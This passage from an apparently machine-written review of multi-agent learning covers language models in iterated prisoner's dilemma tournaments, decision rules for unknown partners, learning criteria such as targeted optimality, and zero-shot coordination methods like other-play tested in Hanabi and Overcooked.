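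Li, Nath and Al-amin (2026), in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, use "dominant" in another sense, for strategies that remember two rounds, which together made up 61 per cent of a simulated population once it had settled. That figure is their share of the population in a chosen pool, and it also doesn't show how they would do against every partner.

### Language models as entrants

Recent tournaments include language models, text-generating programs that researchers can ask for a move in each round. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven evolutionary tournaments in which higher-scoring strategies gained copies over five phases. Most began with two copies each of ten conventional programs and two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Google's Gemini series. The prompts stated the payoffs and the probability that the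 match would end after each round.

| Language models | w | Largest groups among the final 24 players |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 0.9 | Win-stay, lose-shift (6), grim trigger (5) |
| Newer pair | 0.9 | Bayesian (7), OpenAI model (3) |
| Older pair | 0.75 | Tit for tat (3) |
| Newer pair | 0.75 | No change, two copies of each |
| Newer pair | 0.25 | Gemini (16), suspicious tit for tat (8) |

The Bayesian program estimates which of four simple strategies its partner is using and plays a best response to the likeliest one.

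Payne and Alloui-Cros found that the leaders at w = 0.9 changed when they replaced the two older language models with newer ones but kept the other 20 starting players. They attribute the success of grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift partly to the older Gemini model, which cooperated only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the newer one.

The ranking of the two newer models also depended on the field of opponents. In the mixed population at w = 0.9, the OpenAI model finished with three copies and Gemini with two. A separate tournament with the same w began with four copies each of Gemini, the OpenAI model, an Anthropic model, the Bayesian program and a random player. Gemini grew to six copies and the OpenAI model shrank to three.

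Lowering w had a larger effect. At w = 0.25, always defecting earns 5.3 against tit for tat and always cooperating earns only 4, so retaliation is too weak to make cooperation worthwhile. Gemini cut its cooperation rate to 2 per cent, while the OpenAI model cooperated 96 per cent of the time and had died out by the third phase. Only Gemini and suspicious tit for tat survived. Gemini was more numerous, but that doesn't show it was the better strategy by then, because the two defect in almost every round when they meet.

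The absence of change at w = 0.75 is harder to interpret. Payne and Alloui-Cros take it as a sign of a stable balance among the strategies, but they rounded the populations to whole numbers, which hid small differences in score. A strategy with two copies could normally gain a third copy only by scoring about 12 per cent above average.

Each condition also had only one run, so a difference of one or two copies could be chance. All the language models used have newer successors. The results point in the same direction as those from the larger tournaments of conventional programs, but they are much weaker evidence.

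*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compares language models with 240 conventional strategies and finds that the models do as well as the best known strategies, and sometimes better. This comparison covers many more opponents than the tournaments above, but the results of those tournaments give little reason to expect the same ranking against a different set of opponents.

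*Not Yet* (2026) describes a more direct test of the effect of the field, using a game where players divide limited resources among several contests. Three tournaments were held under the same rules. The first had only human entries, the second included some from language models, and the third had equal numbers of both. But participants could submit new strategies each time, so a change in the ranking could reflect the new strategies as well as the new mix of opponents.

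## Standards for a good strategy when the partner is unknown

A tournament score averages a strategy's payoffs over the field, so using it to choose a strategy implies a judgement about which partners matter and how much. Other ways of combining the same payoffs can lead to a different choice. In the example below, a player must pick one of three strategies without knowing which of two partners it will meet.

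| | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Lowest payoff | Largest shortfall | Average if partner 1 has probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| **B** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| **C** | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.8 |

Strategy A is the best response to partner 1, and strategy B is the best response to partner 2. A cautious player who compares only each strategy's lowest payoff chooses B, which never earns less than 4. A player who assigns partner 1 a probability of 0.7 and maximises expected payoff chooses A.

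The shortfall, or *regret*, is the gap between what a strategy earns with a partner and what the best response to that partner would earn. B earns 4 with partner 1 when A would have earned 10, so its shortfall there is 6. C falls short by 3 with partner 1 and by 1 with partner 2. A player who wants the largest shortfall to be as small as possible therefore chooses C, even though C is not the best response to either partner. In symbols, the three rules are:

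- worst case: max over π of min over φ of J(π, φ)
- expected payoff: max over π of Σ p(φ) · J(π, φ), where p(φ) is the probability of partner φ
- *minimax regret*: min over π of max over φ of [max over π′ of J(π′, φ) − J(π, φ)]

We can't apply the equilibrium standard yet, because the table leaves out the partner's payoffs. Suppose "partner 1" and "partner 2" are two actions open to a single partner. The equilibrium strategy is A if that partner always earns more from action 1. It is B if the partner always earns more from action 2 or if the game is zero-sum. C is a best response only to a partner who takes action 1 with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2, so it can be an equilibrium strategy only if the partner is willing to randomise in that way.

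### What each rule assumes

Maximising expected payoff requires probabilities for the possible partners, though they can be rough. In the example, B is best if the probability of partner 1 is below 1/4, C is best between 1/4 and 1/2, and A is best above 1/2. Two players who put the probability at 0.6 and 0.9 would both choose A. It is harder to justify assigning any probabilities at all to partners nobody has met.

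When the probabilities are known, the strategy with the highest expected payoff also has the lowest expected shortfall. A player who always knew the right response would have a fixed expected payoff, 8.2 in the example, and a strategy's expected shortfall is that number minus its own expected payoff. A has the highest expected payoff, 7, so it has the lowest expected shortfall, 1.2. *ROTATE* (2025) shows this equivalence for *ad hoc teamwork*, in which an agent must cooperate with teammates it has not trained with. Payoffs and shortfalls lead to different choices only when the player looks at the worst case instead of the average.

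The worst-case rule needs a list of possible partners but no probabilities, and a single partner with whom every strategy does badly can make it useless. If every strategy earns 0 with a partner 3, then A, B and C all have a lowest payoff of 0 and the rule cannot separate them. Minimax regret still favours C, because no other choice of strategy would have helped with partner 3. For agents that know nothing about their future teammates, *ROTATE* recommends minimising the worst-case shortfall from a best response, counting only competent teammates. In practice the method aims only to make this shortfall small, because reducing it to zero would require a best response to every teammate.

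Minimax regret also has a flaw, because the choice can depend on strategies the player does not use. If we add a strategy D that earns 0 with partner 1 and 10 with partner 2, the largest shortfalls become 10 for A, 6 for B, 7 for C and 10 for D, so the player switches from C to B. The worst-case choice and the choice under the 0.7 prior stay the same. The switch is odd for a player who would never use D, though one can defend it on the grounds that D shows how much the player could have gained with partner 2.

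Randomising can also reduce the worst shortfall. In the original table, a player who chooses A with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3 expects 8 with partner 1 and 2 with partner 2. Each is 2 short of the best result with that partner, while the worst shortfall for C alone is 3.

Neither worst-case rule covers partners missing from the list. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) bounds the loss they can cause. Suppose a designer finds the strategy with the best worst case over a training set of scenarios, and every scenario in a larger set lies within a distance ε of one in the training set. That strategy's worst case over the larger set is lower by at most εT²‖ρ‖/2, where T is the episode length and ‖ρ‖ is the largest reward in a single step. The guarantee weakens quickly as episodes get longer. With 100 steps and rewards of at most 1, an ε of 0.01 allows a loss of 50 points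 out of a possible 100.

### Equilibrium play in a rock-paper-scissors tournament

Shoham and colleagues use the rock-paper-scissors championships described earlier to argue that an entrant playing the equilibrium strategy would not win. That strategy is to throw at random, which prevents opponents from outguessing the player but gives up any chance of exploiting their habits. A random player wins half of all matches, whoever the opponents are. A straight knockout among 495 entrants takes nine rounds, so this player has a 1 in 512 chance of winning the title, about the same as an average entrant. Someone who could read opponents well enough to win 60 per cent of matches would have a chance of about 1 in 100.

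Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, argue that we should look at whether the population as a whole resembles an equilibrium, rather than at the winner's strategy. If one entrant throws at random and the other 494 follow worthless hunches, the champion will almost certainly be someone with a hunch. The population can resemble an equilibrium even if every member follows a fixed pattern, as long as nobody could expect to do better against that mix of patterns. To show that the Toronto field was out of equilibrium, one would need to identify a strategy with a positive expected payoff against it, which a champion's report of reading minds does not do.

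The trade-off remains despite this objection. Suppose a partner throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then earns an average of 0.25 a throw. A player who throws paper with probability x and otherwise picks at random earns an average of 0.25x a throw, but loses an average of x a throw if the partner switches to always throwing scissors. How far the player should move from the safe strategy of random play depends on how confident the player is that the partner's habit will last.

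Shoham and colleagues argue that equilibrium is a poor guide to what real players will do or should do in a repeated game, because there are too many strategies for them to consider. They do not reject it altogether, and expect it to be more useful when the one-shot game is simple and repeated many times. For example, they believe that two people who played rock-paper-scissors for long enough would drift towards random throws. They also credit approximate equilibria with helping programmers build strong poker programs, but two-player poker is zero-sum. In other games, an equilibrium strategy can lose even its safety, as it did for the equilibrium player in the Battle of the Sexes.

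### Five research agendas

Shoham and colleagues traced much of the confusion over standards to researchers who were working on different problems without saying so. They identified five agendas:

- The *computational* agenda treats learning as a way to calculate something about a game. For example, George Brown proposed *fictitious play* in 1951 as a method for finding equilibria of zero-sum games. Each simulated player best-responds to the frequencies of the other's past moves.
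- The *descriptive* agenda asks how people, animals or organisations actually learn, and judges a model by how well it fits their behaviour.
- The *normative* agenda asks which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another, so that nobody would gain by changing to a different rule.
- The *cooperative prescriptive* agenda asks how a designer should program several agents that share one payoff. The measures of success are the payoff they reach together and the time, computation and communication they need.
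- The *non-cooperative prescriptive* agenda asks how a single agent should act to earn a high payoff, given a class of partners it might meet.

The choice among A, B and C belongs to the non-cooperative prescriptive agenda. Shoham and colleagues say that researchers must also justify the class of partners, and that reaching an equilibrium is not a goal in itself under this agenda. Most of the results they surveyed instead concerned whether two copies of the same algorithm settle into an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

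### Where the replies disagree

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the article in 2007 together with several replies. The replies described here all accept that researchers should state which problem they are solving, but they disagree about which problems are worth solving and how much equilibrium helps.

Fudenberg and Levine reject the normative agenda. They write that economists mainly want to know when play will come to look like an equilibrium, and that assuming the learning rules start in equilibrium begs that question. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) complain that game theorists do not require the learning algorithms to be rational. Their work is the only example of the agenda that Shoham and colleagues could find. The two positions are compatible because an economist has to take people's learning rules as they are, while a software designer chooses one and has good reason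 to ask whether other designers would gain by choosing differently.

A more substantial disagreement concerns a player's influence on its partner. Shoham and colleagues hold that learning cannot be separated from teaching, citing the small game in which a player who keeps choosing Up teaches its partner to play Right. Fudenberg and Levine answer that this depends on whether players keep meeting the same partner. In a fixed pair with w = 0.9, a player can expect nine more rounds with the same partner. If 1,000 players are matched at random each round, it can expect only 0.009, and choosing the action with the highest payoff in the current round is usually close to optimal. They allow an exception when players care enough about the distant future, since a bad reaction can spread from one partner to the next. The dispute is therefore partly about which setting is typical. For two firms or two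 programs that deal with each other every day, Shoham and colleagues have the stronger case.

Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, defend equilibrium on different grounds. In evolutionary models, a population returns to an evolutionarily stable strategy after a small disturbance. Such strategies are also Nash equilibria, so some equilibria can be used to predict where a system will end up even if no player calculates one. One of their examples is a simulated market with ten traders, half of whom start with a bidding rule that imitates human behaviour and half with an automated one. All the traders end up using the automated rule if the market matches buyers and sellers only at set times, and the humanlike rule if trades can happen whenever someone makes an offer.

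Their analysis also combines equilibrium with a prior. They assume that every starting mixture of strategies is equally likely, and weight each equilibrium's payoffs by how many mixtures lead to it. Tuyls and Parsons acknowledge that the result depends on this assumption and on the short list of bidding rules.

Tuyls and Parsons also want to merge the two prescriptive agendas. Shoham and colleagues had written that equilibrium analysis rarely matters for cooperating agents, because such agents cannot depart from their programs. Tuyls and Parsons reply with the example of parents who each want only to get their own children to school quickly, but who end up sharing the driving because it saves everyone time. The example shows cooperation without a shared payoff, but the parents are free to stop, so it doesn't contradict the claim about agents that cannot depart from their programs. Engineers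 can face either case. Someone who builds every controller in a network can set all the learning rules and payoffs, but someone who adds one controller to a network of other people's machines can't set them for those machines.

Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, breaks most sharply with game theory. Stone works on robot football, where each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and must decide what to do ten times a second with incomplete information. He argues that writing this down as a game, though possible in principle, would not help anyone build a good team. His own programs learned selected skills, such as how and where to pass, without explicitly modeling what the opponents were likely to do. He doubts that any single learning algorithm is right for all such problems.

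Stone's position is hard to reconcile with the other replies if the aim is one theory of multi-agent learning. It fits better with the last point in Shoham and colleagues' article, that algorithms with formal guarantees often fail in practice and researchers should also test them by experiment. Descriptive work may need even less theory. Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, report that surprisingly simple models without foresight can predict how people learn in some multi-agent settings.

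### Convergence and rationality

Within the non-cooperative prescriptive agenda, researchers have proposed formal tests that a learning algorithm should pass. Shoham and colleagues believe that Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, were the first in artificial intelligence to propose such tests. Their tests refer to *stationary* strategies, which choose among the actions with the same probabilities in every round, whatever happened earlier.

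- *Rationality*: if the partner's strategy converges to a stationary strategy φ, the learner's strategy converges to a stationary best response to φ in the one-shot game.
- *Convergence*: the learner's strategy always converges to some stationary strategy.

No learner can be sure of passing both tests against every partner, because a partner could wait until the learner has settled on a strategy and then change its own. Bowling and Veloso therefore proved convergence only for *self-play*, in which the learner plays a copy of itself, and only for a restricted class of repeated games. Their algorithm follows a principle they call "Win or Learn Fast", adjusting its strategy slowly when it is doing well and quickly when it is doing badly.

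A learner can pass both tests and still earn very little. Suppose it always defects in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and its partner uses tit for tat. The partner soon defects in every round too, and defection is the best response to constant defection. The learner has converged and is rational in Bowling and Veloso's sense, but it earns 1 per round when steady cooperation would have earned it 3.

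Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, also object to the demand that play should settle down at all. They use the game of Chicken, in which each of two drivers can dare or yield:

| | Partner dares | Partner yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Yield** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

Two players who take turns daring earn an average of 2.5 each, while in the only symmetric equilibrium of the one-shot game, each dares with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 1.33. A convergence test rules out taking turns because the players never stop changing their actions. Powers and Shoham think it is a mistake to set requirements for how an agent plays when the designer cares about what it earns. The tests also have no time limit, so an algorithm can pass them after any number of bad rounds.

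### Targeted optimality, safety and self-play

Powers and Shoham proposed three requirements on average payoff instead. The designer first chooses a *target class* of partners. For any margin ε and any failure probability δ, however small, the algorithm must meet all three with probability at least 1 − δ once the game has lasted long enough:

- *Targeted optimality*: against any partner in the target class, the average payoff is at least V_BR − ε, where V_BR is what a best response to that partner would earn.
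- *Safety*: against any partner at all, the average payoff is at least the security level minus ε.
- *Compatibility*: in self-play, the average payoff is at least V_self − ε. V_self is the lowest payoff the player gets in any Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without making the other worse off.

"Long enough" here means a number of rounds that grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of outcomes in the game and the range of its payoffs.

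The requirements combine several of the rules from the start of the section. The algorithm must have almost no shortfall against partners in the target class and must satisfy the worst-case rule against all others. A player can meet these requirements because it can learn about the partner during the game, unlike the player choosing among A, B and C.

Powers and Shoham's algorithm, MetaStrategy, targets stationary partners. It begins as a "bully", choosing the strategy that would give it the highest payoff if the partner best-responded. If that earns too little, it tries best responses to the partner's past moves. It then settles on a best response if the partner looks stationary, keeps the bully strategy if that has worked, and otherwise responds to the partner's recent play. Whenever its average payoff falls below the security level, it switches to a maxmin strategy for a while. The number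 of rounds it needs is proportional to (b/ε)³/δ, where b is the payoff range, so halving the margin ε requires eight times as many rounds.

In tests, MetaStrategy played ten other strategies in many kinds of game, with 200,000 rounds per match. It earned more than any other strategy against every partner except itself. The pure bully did better against MetaStrategy, because MetaStrategy always gives way to it. Bullying is still not good general advice. Stone points out that teaching works only on a partner who learns, and two bullies in Chicken both dare and earn nothing.

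These results count only the last 20,000 rounds of each match, so they leave out whatever the algorithms lost while exploring. They also depend on the mix of partners, as the results of any tournament do.

The main weakness of the requirements is the choice of target class. Stationary partners are easy to learn about, but few interesting partners behave that way. In *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, Powers and Shoham extend the target class to partners who react to the last k rounds, which includes tit for tat. The exploration needed grows exponentially with k. If each player has two actions, there are 1,024 possible histories of five rounds and over a million of ten.

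Grim trigger belongs to this larger class, and a player can identify it only by defecting, after which it never cooperates again. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, give a starker case in which the partner may be either grim trigger or a strategy that cooperates until the player cooperates once and then defects forever. Whichever move the player makes first, one of these two possible partners would respond by defecting forever.

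One solution is to compare the learner only with what is still achievable after an initial period of exploration. This makes the requirement possible to meet, but it ignores even large, lasting losses caused by the exploration. A learner that defects once against grim trigger and then earns 1 a round forever counts as optimal, although it could have earned 3 a round by cooperating.

The 2007 paper also strengthens the self-play requirement. Two learners that always defect in the prisoner's dilemma meet the original version if equilibria of the one-shot game count. The new version requires an average result that can't be improved for one player without making the other worse off, which rules out permanent mutual defection. Powers and colleagues extend the criterion to any number of players and call it *guarded optimality*.

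Powers and colleagues show that in Chicken, someone who knew that others used such an algorithm would not want to use it too. A safe algorithm must earn at least its security level of 1 against a partner who always dares, and it can do so only by yielding almost every time, so always daring against it earns nearly 4. Two safe algorithms cannot both earn that much against each other, so at least one designer would gain by switching to always daring. Safety therefore rules out the equilibrium between learning rules that is the goal of the normative agenda.

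Good results in self-play may also be weak evidence that an algorithm can cooperate with anyone else. The 2007 algorithm for stationary partners begins by repeating one action for a set number of rounds and then another, so that copies can recognise each other. The copies then follow a fixed procedure for agreeing on a joint plan. If a partner is just as willing to cooperate but doesn't follow the procedure, the algorithm classes it as non-cooperating and, in a two-player game, falls back on its security level.

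## Coordinating with a partner who uses another convention

Two players can want the same outcome and still fail to reach it. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of chess players at the 2021 World Cup, some of whom offered a handshake while others offered a fist bump. Each greeting is a *convention*, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both players use it.

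Copies of the same program share their conventions automatically, but separately trained programs may not.

### Self-play and cross-play

Many learning programs train by self-play, which in a common-payoff game means searching for the strategy π that maximises J(π, π), the payoff when both players use π. If the two seats differ, for example because one player moves first, π specifies what to do in each seat.

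To find out whether a strategy works with other partners, researchers run the training several times from different random starting points and pair the results. The *cross-play* score of two separately trained strategies π₁ and π₂ is

½ · [J(π₁, π₂) + J(π₂, π₁)]

where the first strategy in each bracket takes the first seat. A large gap between the self-play and cross-play scores means that the strategies work well only with their own copies.

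The driving game shows how such a gap arises. Suppose a program goes left with probability p. Two copies pick the same side with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest when p is one half and rises as p moves toward 0 or 1. If random initial settings make the program go left 51 per cent of the time, going left earns a slightly higher average reward than going right, because the copy also goes left slightly more often. Training therefore raises p, which increases the advantage of going left, until both copies always go left. A program that starts at 49 per cent ends up always going right.

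Every run ends with a perfect self-play score of 1, but two separate runs end on the same side only half the time, so the average cross-play score is one half. A driver who chose a side by tossing a coin would get the same average score with any partner. The designer cannot detect this problem from the self-play score.

Self-play has nevertheless produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) explains that optimal strategies in a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable, so it does not matter which one a training run finds. An unexpected move by the opponent can even help. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a zero-sum example in which a program plans for a payoff of 3 and gets 7 when its human opponent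 makes a mistake. In the paper's common-payoff example, the program plans for 8 and gets 1, because its plan depended on the human making the right move.

### The lever game

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ask how to prepare for a partner when there has been no chance to train together or agree on a plan. They call this *zero-shot coordination* and illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both receive its payoff. Otherwise, they receive nothing. Nine of the levers have a payoff of 1.0 and one has a payoff of 0.9. The players share no labels for the levers, so "the third from the left" means nothing to a partner.

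A program trained by self-play learns to choose one of the nine levers that pay 1.0, because two copies that both choose it earn the maximum. Which of the nine it learns to choose depends on chance, so two separately trained programs match about one time in nine, for an expected payoff of about 0.11. Two players can earn 0.9 every time by both choosing the lever that pays 0.9, which they can identify because it is the only one with that payoff.

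If all ten levers had a payoff of 1.0, two strangers trying to pick the same one could do no better than choose at random, for an expected payoff of 0.1. Lowering one lever's payoff to 0.9 makes it distinctive, so both can choose it and get 0.9.

### Averaging over symmetries

Hu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a training objective called *other-play*. A *symmetry* of a game is a relabelling of its actions, observations and states that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine 1.0 levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. If G is the set of all symmetries and g(π) is the strategy π after relabelling g, other-play looks for

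max over π of the average over g in G of J(π, g(π))

The player thus trains with a partner who has the same strategy but may have attached different labels to things that are really alike.

To apply this to the lever game, let q be the probability that π chooses the 0.9 lever. The partner chooses that lever with probability q too, since no symmetry moves it. Relabelling spreads the rest of the partner's probability evenly over the other nine levers, giving each (1 − q)/9. The player chooses one of those nine with probability 1 − q and then matches the partner with probability (1 − q)/9. The objective is therefore

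0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

This curve bends upwards, so its maximum lies at one end. It is 0.9 when q is 1 and 0.11 when q is 0, so other-play chooses the 0.9 lever. It would still choose that lever if the reward were only 0.12. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, programs trained with other-play from 30 random starts scored 0.9 both in training and with new partners.

The 0.9 lever is still not the best choice with every partner:

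| | Own copy | Separately trained self-play program | Other-play program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One of the 1.0 levers** | 1 | 0.11 | 0 |
| **The 0.9 lever** | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Treutlein and colleagues note that an agent trained to respond to a population of self-play programs would choose at random among the 1.0 levers. This is the best response, because those programs never choose the 0.9 lever. If a share s of the possible partners use other-play and the rest use self-play, the 0.9 lever earns 0.9s on average and any other lever earns (1 − s)/9, so the 0.9 lever is better once s exceeds about 11 per cent. Hu and colleagues prove that other-play is the best learning rule for both designers to adopt, but they assume that the partner's designer faces the same problem and reasons about it in the same way.

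### Other-play in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other hints about colours and numbers and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Three mistakes end the game. Because hints are scarce, players benefit from conventions that give a hint extra meaning.

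The five colours are interchangeable, so swapping them in any way is a symmetry. In each training game, the researchers gave each player its own random relabelling of the colours. They combined this with an existing self-play method, and with a version of that method that also learned to predict whether a card was playable. For each combination, they trained 12 programs and paired them:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
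|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, while the cross-play scores range from nearly nothing to nearly perfect. With plain self-play, one program hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Card prediction, though unrelated to symmetry, helped more than other-play. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encouraged the programs to act on what they knew about the cards.

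Relabelling the colours rules out a convention in which blue means one thing and red another. It still allows one in which a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card", and one of the other-play programs learned this convention. The simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with one another, but larger ones developed more varied strategies and cooperated less well.

The researchers then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best other-play program and one with a leading self-play program. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. They lost by making three mistakes in 45 per cent of games with the first and 85 per cent with the second. When two people played the same deck, one with each program, the other-play program scored higher in 15 of 20 cases, lower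 in three and the same in two.

This is a small test of two hand-picked programs, but the difference is large. The self-play program had scored 20.99 in cross-play with programs that differed from it only in their random starting point, more than twice its score with people. Good cross-play between programs of the same design is therefore much easier than good play with humans.

### Ties that symmetry cannot break

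Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the argument for other-play after formalizing the problem as a *label-free coordination game*. Each designer receives a copy of the same task with randomly assigned labels, runs a learning algorithm on it and keeps one of the resulting agents. The agents then play together in the original task. The goal is to find one algorithm to recommend to every designer.

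Recommending other-play is not always enough, because Treutlein and colleagues show that it can have several solutions, even when relabelled versions of a solution are counted as one. In their two-stage lever game, two players choose between two levers, see what the other chose and then choose again. They score 1 in each round if they match and −1 if they do not.

No strategy does better than chance in the first round, because the levers are alike. If the players match, they can match again in two ways, by both repeating their first choice or by both switching to the other lever. If they don't match, the best they can do is choose at random again.

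Two players who both repeat or both switch earn 2 if they match in the first round and an average of −1 if they do not, for an overall average of 0.5. But when a repeater meets a switcher, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and the overall average falls to −0.5, which is worse than the average of 0 from choosing at random throughout.

Other-play cannot choose between repeating and switching, because no relabelling of the levers turns one into the other. It never pairs a repeater with a switcher in training, so both strategies get the highest possible score. In the experiments, separate runs learned each strategy about equally often. When Hu and colleagues added other-play alone in Hanabi, a gap of more than 8 points remained. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the same problem, and not just imperfect training, may explain part of that gap.

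Treutlein and colleagues propose a remedy called *other-play with tie-breaking*. Each designer trains several other-play strategies, scores them with a shared function and keeps the highest-scoring one. In the experiments, this function was a neural network with random settings, which all designers generated from the same seed. Treutlein and colleagues prove that the method is optimal in the label-free game, and in their tests it came close to the best possible cross-play score.

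Treutlein and colleagues solved the problem they had defined, but concluded that it was the wrong problem. A shared random seed is itself an arbitrary convention, and designers who can agree on one could almost as well agree on which lever to pull. The method is useful if a central authority can give everyone the same tie-breaking function, but it doesn't help agents coordinate with a partner who has never heard of it. Treutlein and colleagues would accept a more natural tie-break, such as a preference for simple strategies, which would favour repeating over switching.

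A natural tie-break isn't always available. In another of their games, one player has an extra task in the last round, which distinguishes the two players. Other-play then produces a rule for recovering from a first-round mismatch: one particular player switches levers and the other stays. The rule works perfectly if both players know it, but the extra task gives no reason to prefer one player over the other as the one who switches. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random. But in the label-free game, choosing at random earns 0 on average in the second round and the arbitrary rule earns 1, so maximizing the score favors the rule.

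They suggest that designers should instead be allowed to share only high-level ideas, and not code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and they do not formally define the new version of the problem. People often solve such problems with information that these games exclude by design. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York may both think of the same landmark, but only because they both know the names and histories of places there.

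### Learning a wider set of symmetries

Other-play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries, and it doesn't handle arbitrary conventions that aren't relabellings of each other. Muglich and colleagues address both limits with *expected return symmetries*. An ordinary symmetry must preserve every rule and payoff of the game, but an expected return symmetry only has to turn each of the best self-play strategies into another of the best. The strategies considered here also try other actions occasionally.

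For example, suppose two players can both choose action 0 and receive 1 point immediately, or both choose action 1 and receive the point a step later. Swapping the actions changes when the reward arrives, so it is not a symmetry of the game. But both conventions earn the same total reward, and the swap turns one into the other, so it is an expected return symmetry. Other-play can use it to prepare a player for a partner who uses the other convention.

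The method finds these symmetries by experiment. Each designer trains a set of self-play strategies, freezes them and searches for transformations that leave their scores intact. The designer then trains a new strategy with other-play, using the transformations found. In Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues compared groups of five programs:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
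| Other-play with all 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-play with 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |

The learned symmetries did far better than the full set of colour symmetries, even though using them did not require the designers to know anything about the game's structure. Plain self-play averaged 4.02, but it usually scored much lower, with a median of just 0.12.

The results were less impressive in Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which players have different information. The average cross-play score rose from 6.7 to 15.8, while the self-play score fell from 162.3 to 27.8. Muglich and colleagues correctly describe the gap between the two scores as much smaller, but about 94 per cent of the reduction came from the programs doing worse with their own copies. The cross-play score matters more than the gap, because a program that does equally badly with every partner has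 no gap.

Muglich and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't resolve the tie between repeating and switching in the game with two levers. With three levers, there is no tie. After a mismatch, both players can move to the lever neither has used, and after a match, they can only repeat, because switching would leave two levers to choose from.

### Cooking with people

Much of the work with human partners started with Carroll and colleagues, who built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points. The researchers designed most of the game's five kitchens to make coordination difficult. In Coordination Ring, for instance, the cooks share a narrow loop and need to go round it in the same direction.

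Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split the recordings in half. They trained a program on each half to imitate human play. One imitator served as a training partner for a new agent, and the other stood in for an unfamiliar human in the tests. They compared the new agent with one trained by self-play and one trained in a group of three agents.

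The agents trained by self-play or in a group did very well when paired with themselves and much worse with the simulated human. The agent trained with an imitator did better with the simulated human. The simulated human's weak play could not explain the whole shortfall, because an agent trained directly with that partner earned far more than the self-play agent.

The researchers recruited 60 participants online to test the agents with people, and paired each participant with one of the three agents. Everyone played all five kitchens, for 400 time steps each. The agent trained with an imitator had the highest average score in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the group-trained agent (p < 0.01) was statistically significant.

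This analysis excluded some broken recordings and 41 games in which, according to the researchers, people were mostly testing or obstructing the agent. With those 41 games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The result is therefore less certain than the simulations suggest, although the direction is the same.

The researchers' observations, which they call speculative, help explain the scores. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually acted as if traffic would flow in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only one and waited beside it while the human filled the other. People learned these habits during the game and worked around them, which the simulated human could not do. This may be why self-play agents did relatively better with real people.

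Knowledge about the partner helped only if it was accurate enough for the method that used it. Carroll and colleagues also tested a program that planned its moves from a model of the partner. It did well when the model was exact, but when they gave it the imitator's model and paired it with the other simulated human, the pair often got stuck in loops and earned little or nothing.

### How large the gap is now

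Plain self-play still produces very large gaps. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained ten agents with each of several methods and reported these averages for self-play and for their own method, *state blocking*:

| Task | Self-play training: own copy | Self-play training: other runs | State blocking: own copy | State blocking: other runs |
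|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 246 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 333 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 257 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 193 | 160 |
| Four destinations | 990 | 77 | 982 | 957 |

The first four tasks are Overcooked kitchens. In the fifth, four agents must each reach a different one of four destinations, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained by self-play lost between 26 and 95 per cent of their score when they played with agents from other training runs. State blocking trains an agent alongside partners that have learned to avoid certain situations and so do the task differently. Agents trained this way lost between almost nothing and 32 per cent.

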